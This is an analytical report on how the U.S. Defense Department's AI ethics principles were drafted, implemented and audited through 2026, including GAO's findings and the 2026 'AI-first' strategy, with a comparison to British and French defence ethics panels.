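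Both versions of the **Reliable** principle require testing over a system's whole life, within defined uses. The board wanted tests of safety, security and "robustness", but the Pentagon replaced "robustness" with "effectiveness". A robust system keeps working when conditions change or an enemy tries to fool it, while an effective one may do its job only in the conditions its makers expected. Safety and security tests may still catch some of the faults that robustness tests would have found.

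The board's **governable** principle called for systems that could detect and avoid "unintended harm or disruption", and that a person or an automatic mechanism could shut down if they showed "unintended escalatory or other behavior". The adopted version requires designers to provide the ability to detect and avoid "unintended consequences" and to disengage or deactivate systems that show "unintended behavior". The Pentagon removed the words "human or automated", which the board had added after its only reported dispute over the principles, and returned to nearly the draft wording.

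The board's wording had allowed either a person or an automated process to switch a system off, so deleting it did not remove a guarantee of human control. But designers were no longer prompted to specify who or what would do this. The deleted reference to escalation had mattered to arms control groups, who feared that AI systems could drive a crisis faster than leaders could stop it, but "unintended behavior" is broad enough to include escalation. Neither version contains the Arms Control Association's proposal that autonomous weapons shut down automatically when they lose contact with their operators.

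Lt. Gen. Jack Shanahan, director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), said the principle meant that "there has to be a way to disengage or deactivate" a misbehaving system, according to PBS's *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war*. Taken literally, his explanation would rule out AI weapons that nobody can recall after launch, and the board had tried not to rule those out.

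### The later rules and whom they bind

At first the principles had little force. Officials said they would not field anything that failed to meet them, but there was no guidance yet on how to apply them. Shanahan wanted to use "non-obligatory language in contracts" to ask companies how they planned to comply, and said he was not suggesting enforcement at the beginning, according to Nextgov's *DOD releases first AI ethics principles*.

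In a memorandum of May 2021, the deputy secretary reaffirmed the principles and set out how the Department of Defense (2021) would pursue what it called Responsible AI, its program for putting them into practice. The memorandum has six "tenets":

- governance;
- the trust of the troops who use the systems;
- the product's whole life, including its purchase;
- the formal requirements that a new system must meet;
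- cooperation with allies, universities and industry;
- a trained workforce.

The deputy secretary's memorandum binds the senior officials and commanders who received it, but mostly to procedural tasks. They had 14 days to name representatives to a working council, which had 120 days to report on how to bring Responsible AI into purchasing and 150 days to finish an implementation plan. The deputy secretary did not specify what would happen to a system that failed one of the principles.

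The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology and is separate from the board, issued guidelines for contractors in 2021. *Ethics for an Automated Army* describes a case in which they affected engineering work. A team using the guidelines realized that its software for reading X-rays might keep people with some rare conditions from getting critical care, so it tested the software on rare types of image. This result is more specific than anything in the memorandum. But the guidelines bind a company only if its contract requires them, and the unit does not write contracts for the rest of the Pentagon.

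The implementation plan, the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, came out in 2022. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, it assigns 64 lines of effort to particular offices. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which replaced the JAIC that year, supplies guidance, while the military services and agencies do the work and find the staff and resources themselves. One of the first tasks they completed was appointing people to lead the others. The plan assigns work internally, so an office short of money or specialists can fall behind on it without breaking any rule about what it may build.

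The strongest of these texts is the January 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's department-wide standing order on autonomous weapons. According to the department's official summary, the design, development, deployment and use of weapons with AI must be consistent with the AI principles and the 2022 plan. Officials reviewing a proposed weapon therefore have to consider principles that began as the board's advice.

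It is less clear which weapons they could reject on that basis. Most of the 2022 plan assigns tasks to offices, and it is hard to see how a weapon could be inconsistent with those. Breaking Defense reported that Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the revision, called it "not a major policy change" and said it did not prohibit any particular weapon. The revision added a decision flowchart and a working group to guide officials through the process, but Breaking Defense found no major new limits on development. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the revision kept the ambiguous 2012 phrase about appropriate human judgment. The board changed nothing on that point, since it had borrowed the phrase from the old directive and the new one repeats it.

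The secretary can also rewrite a directive. On June 5, 2026, a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update this one and required yearly reviews afterwards, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. Senator Ruben Gallego asked how the department would protect American troops from mistakes in such a quick revision, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Horowitz told Breaking Defense that he saw "a lot more continuity here than change" in the memorandum. The deadline passed in early September, and no new text appears to have been made public by early December. If the new version leaves out the reference to the principles, they will lose their strongest source of authority over weapons programs.

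### What became of the 12 recommendations

Along with the principles, the board made 12 recommendations, each addressed to a particular office. The recommendations were not binding, but Brookings' *Assessing ethical AI principles in defense* predicted that the department would carry out a substantial number of them. The last column of the table below shows what the department announced in February 2020, ordered in May 2021 or did later. "No order" means that neither the 2020 announcement nor the 2021 memorandum called for the step.

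| Recommendation | Addressed to | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Issue the principles officially | JAIC | Done in 2020; reaffirmed in 2021 |
| 2. Set up a senior AI steering committee | Deputy secretary | A steering group was at work by February 2020; officials would not name its members |
| 3. Build up AI engineering | Research and engineering office, service laboratories | No order |
| 4. Train staff at all levels | All services, commands and agencies | Partly: training for the working council and a plan for workforce skills |
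| 5. Study AI's effects on deterrence and competition | Policy office, Office of Net Assessment | No order |
| 6. Fund research on reproducible results | Research and engineering office | No order |
| 7. Define reliability benchmarks | Research and engineering office | No order; DARPA's ASIMOV program later took up a related problem |
| 8. Improve testing | Developmental testing office | Partly: an order to establish a testing framework |
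| 9. Classify AI uses by risk | JAIC | Partly: a later toolkit for finding and reducing risks |
| 10. Check that the principles are applied | JAIC | Ordered in 2021 |
| 11. Start a multi-university project on AI safety | Research and engineering office, service research offices | No order |
| 12. Hold a yearly conference on AI safety | JAIC | No order |

The department acted most readily on recommendations that called for a policy, a committee or a process. It ordered none of the research the board wanted, although its laboratories may have done similar work under other names. McQuade had called recommendations 1, 3, 9 and 12 the most important, and the department clearly carried out only the first of these. According to CDAO's *Responsible AI*, the risk toolkit helps staff look for problems in a project, but the board had also wanted the department to rank its AI uses, adopt mature, low-risk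 ones quickly and examine the others more closely.

Even the completed steps may not show the board's influence, because the department would have needed an official policy, training and some kind of oversight for any set of AI principles, including one its own lawyers had written.

### Expert help or industry's own rules

On a favorable reading of the board's role, the department already wanted principles and asked people who understood the technology to write them. The board held public hearings, listened to opponents of autonomous weapons and voted in the open, as the 1972 Act required. Its members could offer engineering judgment that the Pentagon would have struggled to find on its own staff. Dana Deasy, the department's chief information officer, thanked them for "thorough and insightful recommendations".

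The board's membership also invites the charge that industry was writing rules for its own customer. Technology companies stood to gain if ethical principles made military work acceptable to their employees and the public. *Pentagon Invests in AI, Issues Principles* (Klare, 2020) reported that the next budget request included $800 million for the JAIC and Project Maven. In the Pentagon's press release, Schmidt, whose company had faced the Maven protest, praised Esper's decision as proof of American commitment to ethics.

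The drafting history only partly supports this charge. Hillis, a technology entrepreneur, argued for stronger control, and a Google vice president explained how to build it, but the department removed the resulting wording. The department also dropped "outcomes" and "robustness". In its own work, the board deferred most clearly to the military, declining to require a full off switch so as not to constrain the military. The board also wrote that it did not intend its principles to "restrict the Department's capabilities".

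The board's omissions are better evidence of leniency toward suppliers. In its supporting document, the board warned that the government shields some defense suppliers from liability when their products harm third parties, and that this may encourage them to take more risks in development. The board did not propose changing that arrangement in any of its 12 recommendations to the Pentagon.

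## What the principles changed in Pentagon AI projects

By the summer of 2025 the five principles had been Pentagon policy for more than five years, long enough to affect how project teams wrote specifications and planned tests. The best available evidence about individual projects is GAO's October 14, 2026 report on how the department was carrying out its Responsible AI guidance. GAO found new oversight bodies in most of the places it looked, but weaker links between the guidance and what engineers had to build.

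### Ten projects out of 378

GAO picked ten parts of the department and asked each about one AI project. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) lists them as the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command, two intelligence agencies and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which works against weapons of mass destruction. For each project, one official answered GAO's questions. The projects included automatic target recognition, in which software picks out possible targets in sensor data, and agentic AI, which carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

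The department had reported 378 AI uses by February 2026, and officials thought the true number was probably higher, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). The survey ran from June 12 to August 14, 2025, and GAO updated its project summaries through March 2026.

The officials answered questions about the six tenets of 2021, the deputy secretary's more procedural version of the principles. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reported that most had taken "at least initial steps" to follow them. All ten components had done something about governance. Nine had set up an oversight body in their guidance or started to, and seven had taken steps to set up oversight activities, so at least two were creating a body without having taken steps to set up its activities.

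The results were weaker on matters closer to the product. Four officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets. In military purchasing, a requirement is a formal statement of what a system must do, and contractors build and test to it. A project can lack requirements based on the tenets without breaking any of them, since its engineers may be careful for other reasons. But one of the six tenets concerns requirements because they can turn a principle into an engineering task, and that apparently hadn't happened in these four projects.

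Seven of the ten officials said someone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and three did not know. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that some projects were at an early stage, which may explain part of the uncertainty. But the "governable" principle depends on monitoring, because someone has to notice that a system is malfunctioning before they can switch it off.

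Six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the system in real operations, and four said theirs had not. The six teams may have been more diligent in looking for risks, as the department wants its teams to be. The other four systems may be harmless, or perhaps nobody had looked hard enough. The yes-or-no answers don't show whether the six teams changed anything after finding the risks, which would be more useful to know.

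### How much ten answers can show

GAO cautioned that its findings may not apply across the department. The ten projects are less than 3 percent of the reported total, and GAO did not choose them at random. Even if it had, and four of the ten lacked aligned requirements, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true share would run from about 12 to 74 percent.

The officials were also describing their own projects and had some reason to make them look well run, so their reassuring answers deserve less weight than their admissions. An official gains little by telling an auditor that requirements do not match department policy, or that nobody has told them about monitoring. The counts of officials who made these admissions, four and three, are therefore probably the most reliable numbers in the survey, even though the sample is small.

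The survey's other limitation, which is harder to overcome, is that it had no comparison group, because the tenets applied to all ten projects. The nine oversight bodies might have come from the tenets or from ordinary program management. The Pentagon tested weapons and reviewed their legality long before 2020, and its rules on autonomous weapons date from 2012. A project official who reports taking a step consistent with a tenet may be describing something the team would have done anyway.

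Auditors would learn more by comparing requirement documents that one office wrote for similar systems before and after February 2020. If the later documents regularly called for a way to deactivate the system and the earlier ones did not, that would suggest the principles had reached the engineers. Auditors would then have to rule out other causes, such as a new type of software that needed such a control.

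The survey took place before the department adopted a very different AI strategy in January 2026, so the answers can't reflect that strategy's effects. The Responsible AI program was also at a low point during the survey, and its main working group had not met for months.

### The council and its staff

The working council created in 2021 was meant to give the Pentagon's services and agencies a permanent place to solve Responsible AI problems together, but it did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials in the AI office blamed competing work, including a toolkit for generative AI and a government-wide effort on AI risk management.

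Officials from four components told GAO that during the months when the council did not meet, they ran into problems that other components could have helped with. Joint Staff officials had trouble coordinating their work under the 2022 implementation plan. The Air Force, which was building its own oversight system, found it hard to learn what other components were doing. The council has since resumed meeting, but it had no charter setting its duties or how often it should meet, and GAO warned that it could lapse again.

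Bot Mutiny reports two problems that more meetings would not have solved. A Marine Corps respondent said the Responsible AI tools weren't available on classified systems, where much of the most sensitive work takes place. An Air Force respondent complained that the data, algorithms or characteristics of suppliers' proprietary models were opaque. This directly obstructs the "traceable" principle, because military staff cannot properly understand a model if the company that made it will not explain how it works. Whatever policy the department has adopted, they would need a contract that entitled them to the information.

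The department was also short of staff. In 2023 it authorized ten Responsible AI positions in its AI office, including one for an AI ethicist. Only three of the ten were filled as of February 2026, a figure also reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). Officials told GAO that the office was "unlikely to fill vacant positions or increase staffing" while it restructured.

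The division had three staff members for 378 reported uses, or one for every 126. At full strength, it would have had one for about every 38. These employees were not meant to review every project, because the 2022 plan leaves most of the work to the services and agencies. But officials in the survey said better access to people who knew the guidelines would help them apply Responsible AI, and the division helps provide that expertise.

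The implementation plan was also behind. In April 2026, about four years after the department issued it, 29 of its 64 lines of effort were unfinished. This count gives naming an official the same weight as developing a difficult test, so it doesn't measure how much of the work was done.

GAO recommended a charter for the council and action on staffing. The department agreed to both but had done neither when NPR checked on October 22, only eight days after the report came out. Its record on an older recommendation, to set a timeline for defining and identifying its AI workforce, is more discouraging. The department partly agreed, planned to label the relevant jobs by September 2026 and said it needed more money to finish. According to GAO, it had sent no further information by September 2025. In the 2026 report, GAO asked Congress to consider ordering the department to act on such earlier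 recommendations.

Czyz told NPR that the tenets were "a memo, right, at the end of the day," rather than a department instruction. People working on military AI understood that the tenets were important, she said, but they were not rules. A team that skipped them was therefore unlikely to face the kind of consequences it would face for exceeding its budget.

### Looking for a system that changed

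None of GAO's main conclusions is about a system that a team redesigned, delayed or canceled because of the principles. Its auditors were reviewing implementation and oversight, so they did not need to look for one. The Department of Defense's Inspector General has also evaluated the AI office, but looked only at how it developed strategy and policy. The Inspector General's staff said they would consider a future evaluation of how the office buys and develops AI products.

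The most specific example remains the X-ray software described in *Ethics for an Automated Army*. The software's developers were already building it when they worked through the Defense Innovation Unit's guidelines, and they added tests for rare conditions. The guidelines plausibly caused this change.

But the example is less convincing on the other questions. The guidelines prompted the team to think about possible harm but didn't advise a particular change. The team may already have planned to cover rare conditions in its tests, since careful developers of medical software would probably do so eventually, even without military ethics principles. A dated test plan from before the exercise would show whether it had. Extra testing changes the product only if the developers fix the problems they find or the department limits how doctors use it. The case shows that guidelines can improve an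 engineer's work, but it doesn't document a decision to alter something the military later fielded.

The Defense Innovation Board's influence was also indirect, since a different office turned the principles into questions that engineers could answer. Most of the change in the projects seems to have come from that step. The word "equitable" is too general for a programmer to know which images to test, but a programmer who is asked who might be harmed can find an answer within an afternoon.

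Stronger examples may exist in classified files or unpublished test reports.

### The case for speed

The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, adopted a new AI strategy on January 9, 2026, that called for an "AI-first" military (Department of War, 2026). Secretary Pete Hegseth signed it as a six-page memorandum, one of three he issued that day, according to *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a guide for contractors by the law firm Holland & Knight.

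Hegseth argued that military AI is a race, and that the United States could lose its advantages in computing, investment and combat data by using them slowly. Because American companies are improving their models very quickly, he argued, troops with models that are months or years old are at a disadvantage. He concluded that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how closely an AI system's behavior matches what people intend. Emil Michael, the department's research and engineering chief, said in GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*, "Speed defines victory in the AI era".

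Under the memorandum, suppliers' latest models were to reach military users within 30 days of public release, and the ability to do this would be a primary criterion for buying models. Seven "Pace-Setting Projects" would serve as examples. One of them, Agent Network, develops AI agents for battle management, from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike. Another, GenAI.mil, gives the department's three million personnel access to commercial AI models. The AI office was to report monthly on how fast the projects deployed their systems, and the department would base future funding mainly on how much people used a system and how it affected missions.

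These measurements may influence a project manager more than any statement of principle. A team that spends an extra month checking how its software treats civilians will look slower in the monthly report. The memorandum has no comparable measure for finding a dangerous fault before deployment. Mission impact could in theory reflect some of the damage such faults cause, but only after the system is in use.

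There is a good case for some of this haste, because when commercial models improve within months, a year-long approval process can leave troops with a product that is worse and no safer. In a speech at SpaceX, Hegseth complained about "staffing and committee cycles measured in months and years". His complaint seems to fit the Responsible AI council, which did not meet for much of a year. GAO proposed giving the council a charter and a schedule, which might have made it faster as well as more useful.

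According to GAO, the 2022 Responsible AI plan was also meant to speed adoption, by giving hesitant people reasons to trust AI. Hegseth shared the goal of quick adoption but saw checks as an obstacle to it rather than a help. Whether checks help or hinder adoption probably depends on the system. A pilot may refuse to rely on an untested targeting aid, and one bad strike could set back its use for years. Someone using a chatbot to summarize a meeting can usually correct its errors and keep using it.

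The memorandum makes little distinction between office software and battle management, and applies its claim about the risks of delay to both. The Defense Innovation Board's proposal to sort AI uses by risk would have allowed much of the speed Hegseth wanted without accepting the same degree of imperfect alignment in every use.

### A board that removes requirements

Hegseth also ordered the research and engineering chief to set up a "Barrier Removal Board" that would meet monthly. The board would have authority to waive any requirement not set by statute and to refer other obstacles to senior leaders. The AI principles and tenets are policies rather than statutes, as are many of the department's testing rules, so the memorandum's wording would allow the board to waive requirements based on them.

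The Defense Innovation Board, which proposed the principles, had only advisory power, whereas the Pentagon gave binding power to a board whose job is to remove requirements so that projects can move faster. Its members can refuse a waiver for a system they consider unsafe, but the memorandum gives no equivalent body the job of slowing a project down.

*Governance as a “Blocker”*, a legal commentary on the memorandum, objects that the memorandum turns oversight from a normal condition of buying AI into something officials can negotiate away. The commentary argues that the memorandum classes testing, security approvals and contracting procedures as obstacles. Hegseth wrote that the department must eliminate "blockers to" a list of activities that includes testing and certification. The commentary's reading is the more natural one because the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid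 experimentation and fielding", but the wording is slightly ambiguous and could also mean getting rid of whatever holds up the tests.

It also warns that the department is losing the people needed to use this authority well. Retirements, buyouts and layoffs have shrunk its contracting workforce. An experienced official can tell a pointless form from a test that prevents an accident, but a board that meets once a month will depend on staff below it to explain the difference.

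### Responsible AI under a new definition

Hegseth's memorandum has a section on "Responsible AI", subtitled "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". Its two main requirements are that the department not use models with ideological "tuning" that keeps them from answering truthfully, and that it use models free of supplier policies that could limit lawful military uses.

The old definition of responsible AI covered how the military should build and use AI, while the new one is mostly about which models it should buy. Under the old definition, a drone program could fall short because nobody had tested the drone in bad weather. The new definition doesn't apply to that drone unless its software contains ideological tuning or its supplier restricts what the military can do with it.

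Hegseth gave the AI office 90 days to create benchmarks for the "objectivity" of models, which would also become a primary purchasing criterion. DefenseScoop reported that the department's contracting-policy director has issued guidance to acquisition leaders to support President Trump's directives on truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Distorted answers from a model would be a problem for an intelligence analyst, but *Governance as a “Blocker”* points out that the memorandum did not define objectivity or give contracting officers a method for judging it.

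The memorandum does not mention or repeal the five ethical principles. It orders the AI office to bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with its directives, which could change the tenets and the 2022 plan. For now, both definitions remain. In October 2026 GAO still described Responsible AI as the department's way of carrying out the principles, and the department agreed to strengthen the council that supports it.

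The most concrete order gave the department's purchasing chief 180 days, until early July 2026, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. A supplier that accepts this language gives up the right to forbid lawful uses, an issue at the center of the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic.

Supporters of the clause argue that military leaders answer to an elected president and to Congress, so a supplier that can forbid a lawful mission has a veto that voters never gave it. Trump's June 2026 memorandum on national security AI applied the same reasoning to software already in use. It directed agencies to ensure that no company or other entity could, without prior approval, disable, degrade or modify a system that troops depend on, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

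But a company may forbid a use because it knows its model performs badly at the task, rather than for moral or political reasons, and the people who trained the model are often best placed to know. The clause removes these limits too. The supplier can still warn the government, which then has to decide whether the model is good enough. *Governance as a “Blocker”* argues that the clause shifts responsibility for managing these risks to the government just as it is losing contracting staff.

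The clause does not require the Pentagon to do everything lawful, so a commander can still decide that a legal use of AI would violate the department's principles. But without the supplier's limits, that restraint has to come from inside the department, where seven of the ten posts in the Responsible AI division were empty.

In 2020 Lt. Gen. Shanahan wanted to introduce the ethical principles to suppliers through non-binding contract language. Six years later the department ordered mandatory language for all AI services, on a fixed schedule, to remove suppliers' restrictions. It could also have used mandatory language to require access to training data or continuous monitoring, two of the gaps the GAO survey identified. The memorandum does direct program managers to insist on open interfaces so that parts from different suppliers can be swapped, but this does not ensure that the models are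 transparent.

The June memorandum replaced a Biden administration policy that the White House accused of imposing "ideological mandates", but it still called for fielded AI to be robust, steerable and controllable, with clear lines of accountability. These requirements overlap with the responsible, reliable and governable principles, and they restore the idea of robustness, which the Pentagon had cut from the board's text in 2020. The overlap makes the board's influence harder to establish, because an administration with little attachment to the board's work arrived at similar requirements.

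### New names and fewer details

Also in January 2026, the department merged the Defense Innovation Board into a new advisory board. The old board had the most obvious reason to ask why the Pentagon had ordered none of the research it proposed, and it no longer exists as a separate body.

The office in charge of Responsible AI had already lost some of its standing. It had reported directly to the deputy secretary until August 14, 2025, the day GAO's survey closed, when Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg placed it under the research and engineering chief. He described the move as a way to drive AI adoption, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025).

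Some analysts feared the change would bury the department's AI work. Andrew Mapes, the office's acting deputy head, said in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* that it had instead allowed the office to move much more quickly. Both could be true, because an office can deliver software faster while having less influence over how other parts of the Pentagon use it. Shanahan told Breaking Defense that he liked the reasoning behind a further reorganization in January 2026 but predicted friction, because it blurred the lines between the AI office, the Defense Innovation Unit and others.

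In September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their official communications. On November 13 the department renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office the Super Intelligence Office, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). In its announcement, reprinted by Soldier Systems (2026), the department described the office's job as getting AI tools to troops "at speed and scale" and did not mention Responsible AI. It promised that existing programs would continue without interruption.

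Vincent (2026) pointed out in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the new name does not change existing AI regulations. The redesign of the office's website may matter more. By late November the site no longer identified any officials except the head of the office and Mapes. Pentagon spokespersons declined to confirm who was running the Maven Smart System, the department's main AI platform for command and intelligence. The "responsible" principle makes department personnel answerable for the AI they develop and use, but outsiders cannot hold anyone to that if they don't know who is in charge.

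## Defense ethics panels in Britain and France

Britain and France set up standing ethics bodies for their armed forces around the time the Pentagon adopted its five principles. France's Defence Ethics Committee (Comité d'éthique de la défense) began work in January 2020, and the AI Ethics Advisory Panel of Britain's Ministry of Defence first met in March 2021. Both could only advise. The British minutes show that members criticized a draft before officials rewrote it, while the French committee published its own finished opinions.

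### A panel run by the ministry it advised

In the panel's terms of reference, the Ministry of Defence asked for advice on the "principles, policies and frameworks" behind ethical AI, but not on individual weapons. The permanent secretary chaired the panel and was also responsible for advising ministers on AI ethics, so he could decide which of the panel's views to pass on. The Defence AI and Autonomy Unit, which had drafted the ministry's AI principles, prepared the members' briefings and kept the minutes. Members therefore got most of their information from the people whose work they were checking.

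The panel had a wider range of outsiders than the Defense Innovation Board. The Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2021) list ten outsiders and five senior officials at the first meeting. Richard Moyes had co-founded Article 36, a group that campaigns for tighter limits on weapons, and Nick Colosimo worked on future capabilities at the arms maker BAE Systems. The outsiders also included Dapo Akande, an international lawyer; Mariarosaria Taddeo, a philosopher of technology at Oxford; and Merel Ekelhof, who was on exchange at the Pentagon's Joint AI Center.

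Officials told members to expect frequent meetings at first and then one every quarter. The panel held its eleventh meeting in December 2025, so it met in roughly half the quarters since its founding. If each meeting lasted two hours, members spent about 22 hours in formal session over almost five years.

### What members changed in the principles

Officials had a full draft before the panel existed. They had consulted more than 120 people from over 80 organizations, with help from the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government advisory body. The center (later the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit) described the principles and the panel as two parts of the same plan in its post *Enabling the responsible use of AI in defence* (2022).

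In March 2021, members reviewed each principle in the draft. The ministry published the final version in June 2022 in *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, its policy on military AI. The table compares the two versions.

| Draft, March 2021 | Members' main comments | Published version, June 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity | Unclear, and overlaps with the laws of war | Same name; requires staff to assess good and bad effects on people over a system's whole life |
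| Accountability | Separate it from responsibility and from human control | Renamed "Responsibility"; still covers accountability and control |
| Explainability and Understanding | Give more detail on what different uses require | Shortened to "Understanding"; asks that relevant people understand a system "appropriately" |
| Bias and Harm Mitigation | Too much about bias, and too narrow an idea of harm | Same name; covers unintended biases and harms |
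| Reliability | Leave out trust, which is hard to measure | Same name; systems must be reliable, robust and secure |

The humanity principle is the best evidence of the panel's influence. Several members disliked its resemblance to the laws of war, and Ekelhof wanted the principles to cover a system's whole life cycle. At the second meeting, members discussed whether the revised version should cover wider effects, such as environmental damage. The published text moved toward addressing all three points, though it still concerns effects on humans.

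However, the officials who presented the draft had their own doubts. They asked the panel whether the humanity principle differed enough from the laws of war, whether the wording on human control weakened accountability, and whether "explainability" or "understanding" was the stricter standard. The ministry later changed all three principles, but the drafters might have made much the same changes without the panel.

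Some advice had no visible effect. Taddeo and Ekelhof wanted human control to have its own principle, but it did not get one. Colosimo asked for thresholds for how often and how badly a system could acceptably fail, weighed against military need. Engineers could have tested systems against such thresholds, but the published principles contain none. The Ministry of Defence has since said that the panel's expertise "underpinned" the principles. The minutes suggest a more modest role, in which members edited a draft that already had five principles, three of which kept their names.

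The panel had even less chance to set the policy on autonomous weapons. British governments had said for years that they did not intend to develop fully autonomous weapons. In October 2021, after a panel meeting, the Ministry of Defence agreed to review how its coming policy would cover them. The published policy opposes weapons that select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement", but it does not rule out AI in weapons. Like the Pentagon's "appropriate" human judgment, this wording leaves the required amount of control to be decided for each system.

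### General uses, not particular weapons

At the second meeting, officials from the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation presented example uses and the ethical risks of each. Members asked whether the examples should include office software, and whether the principles could become checklists for buying equipment. According to the Ministry of Defence minutes, the acting chair then added an item on how the principles might limit the military's freedom of action. Officials blacked out part of that discussion before releasing the minutes.

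The minutes of both March 2021 meetings record no review of a named weapon, and the redactions are unlikely to hide one. The second set of minutes is marked "Official-Sensitive", which belongs to the lowest of Britain's three classification levels, and a discussion of a secret program would normally need a higher one.

In September 2023, the Ministry of Defence recorded representatives of "EC2 Spearhead" among those attending the panel's sixth meeting. Their presence suggests that panel members had some contact with people doing practical work, but it doesn't show that members examined or changed a design.

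In December 2025, Alex Blanchard of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute spoke to the panel about AI that helps people choose targets. According to the Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025), he argued that a false output, such as a civilian labeled as a fighter, causes harm only if a person believes it and acts on it, so safeguards should let users challenge, correct or ignore the system. Panel members added that AI used well before anyone picks a target can shape the final decision unnoticed. They wanted the military to record where AI had contributed to these smaller, earlier steps and who had checked it.

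Britain was building a system of this kind at the time. The Digital Targeting Web will connect sensors, databases and weapons so that forces can find and strike targets faster, and its first elements were due in 2026, according to POST, Parliament's science and technology office. The panel's points were specific enough to affect the system's design, which could, for instance, give operators an easy way to reject a suggested target. But the Digital Targeting Web does not appear in the December minutes, and the three actions agreed at the meeting were to share a speech, plan future meetings and collect more comments on policy.

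### The French committee's two opinions

The French committee could examine other new military technologies as well as AI. Florence Parly, then minister of the armed forces, announced it in an April 2019 speech and launched it in January 2020. Its 18 members were civilians and military personnel, and its chair was Bernard Pêcheur, a senior member of the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court.

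The French committee's first opinion, from September 2020, dealt with the "augmented soldier", one whose physical or mental abilities the military has enhanced. The committee considered drugs, implants and other methods that act on the body itself. It accepted research on them and thought France should not fall behind its enemies, but it opposed using any enhancement that reduces a soldier's control over the use of force, interferes with free will, or makes it harder to return to civilian life. It also ruled out genetic enhancement. For anything else, commanders and doctors would have to weigh the benefits against the risks.

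Parly endorsed the opinion when she made it public that December. She said France would accept "Iron Man's armor" but not Spider-Man's genetic mutation, and would look for ways to put a chip in a uniform before putting one under the skin. She also said that invasive enhancement was not on the ministry's agenda, so the opinion did not stop any announced program. It did set conditions for a later program, but a future minister could loosen them because the committee expected to revisit its position as technology changed.

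In its second opinion, from April 2021, the committee distinguished two kinds of lethal weapon. It defined a fully autonomous weapon as one that can change its own operating rules beyond the limits set for it and can decide to act without a human commander assessing the situation. The committee said France should not use such weapons, because they break the chain of command and cannot be relied on to comply with the laws of war. It still wanted research to continue, partly so that France could defend itself against a less scrupulous country.

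The other category was lethal weapons with some autonomous functions. Software in these weapons may help identify, track or even engage a target, as long as commanders set the limits and remain responsible. A missile that searches a small area for one type of radar could therefore be acceptable even if nobody approves the final strike, but a weapon that gave itself a new mission would not be.

The distinction is clear, but it restricts the military little, because few commanders would want a weapon that rewrites its own orders. The difficult cases are in the permitted category, which includes weapons that many commanders would want because they find targets quickly inside a set area. Whether such a weapon is acceptable depends on how large the area is, how long the weapon searches and how well it recognizes civilians.

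The government had also decided on the prohibition before the committee began its work. In the speech announcing the committee, Parly said France would refuse to leave life-and-death decisions to a fully autonomous machine that escaped human control. The committee then defined what fell on each side of that line. French diplomats used a similar distinction in United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, and in 2022 France joined Germany and other European countries in proposing to outlaw weapons outside human control and regulate the rest. The Red Cross and others had been pressing for a similar two-part approach, so the opinion was at most one source of the proposal. It is hard to identify a French weapon that the ministry canceled, redesigned or bought differently because of either opinion.

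### Publication and access to secrets

A French opinion gives the committee's reasoning but does not say who disagreed. The minutes of the British panel's first meeting mark most comments with the speaker's initials, and they show that a campaigner wanted a broader idea of harm and an arms company's engineer wanted failure thresholds. The minutes of the second meeting and those of December 2025 do not attribute members' points. The panel issued no verdict of its own, which made it easier for the ministry to claim the panel's support and harder for anyone to say that the ministry had rejected its advice.

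The ministry became more transparent under outside pressure. In *MoD’s AI ethics panel expert tells Lord’s Committee*, Drone Wars UK, a group that campaigns against armed drones, reported Taddeo's evidence to a House of Lords inquiry into AI weapons. She called the panel "a good effort in the right direction" but hoped nobody would consider it sufficient. In August 2023 the group published *Military AI*, based on minutes it had obtained under freedom of information law. More than a year after the ministry announced its principles, the guidance meant to help staff apply them was still in draft.

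The following month, the panel's chair told members that interest in their work was growing and that the ministry wanted to publish minutes proactively. The Lords committee finished its report three months later, so its recommendations can't have caused the decision, although the inquiry itself may have. In January 2024 panel members told the Ministry of Defence to publish as much detail as it could. There is more evidence that outsiders changed the panel than that the panel changed equipment.

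Neither panel was guaranteed access to information about secret programs. The British terms of reference gave members no right to ask for the files on a particular weapon. Serving officers on the French committee may have known about programs from their own jobs, but weapons purchases did not have to go through the committee. Both countries have separate legal reviews for new weapons, which deal more directly with the weapons themselves than either panel did.

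### The panels in 2025 and 2026

By 2025, most of the work of applying the British principles had passed to people outside the panel. The ministry had issued more detailed internal rules, Joint Service Publication 936, in 2024, according to its report *Laying the Groundwork* (2025). It had also created posts for Responsible AI Senior Officers, who oversee AI in their parts of the military. Some of these officers observed the panel's February 2025 meeting.

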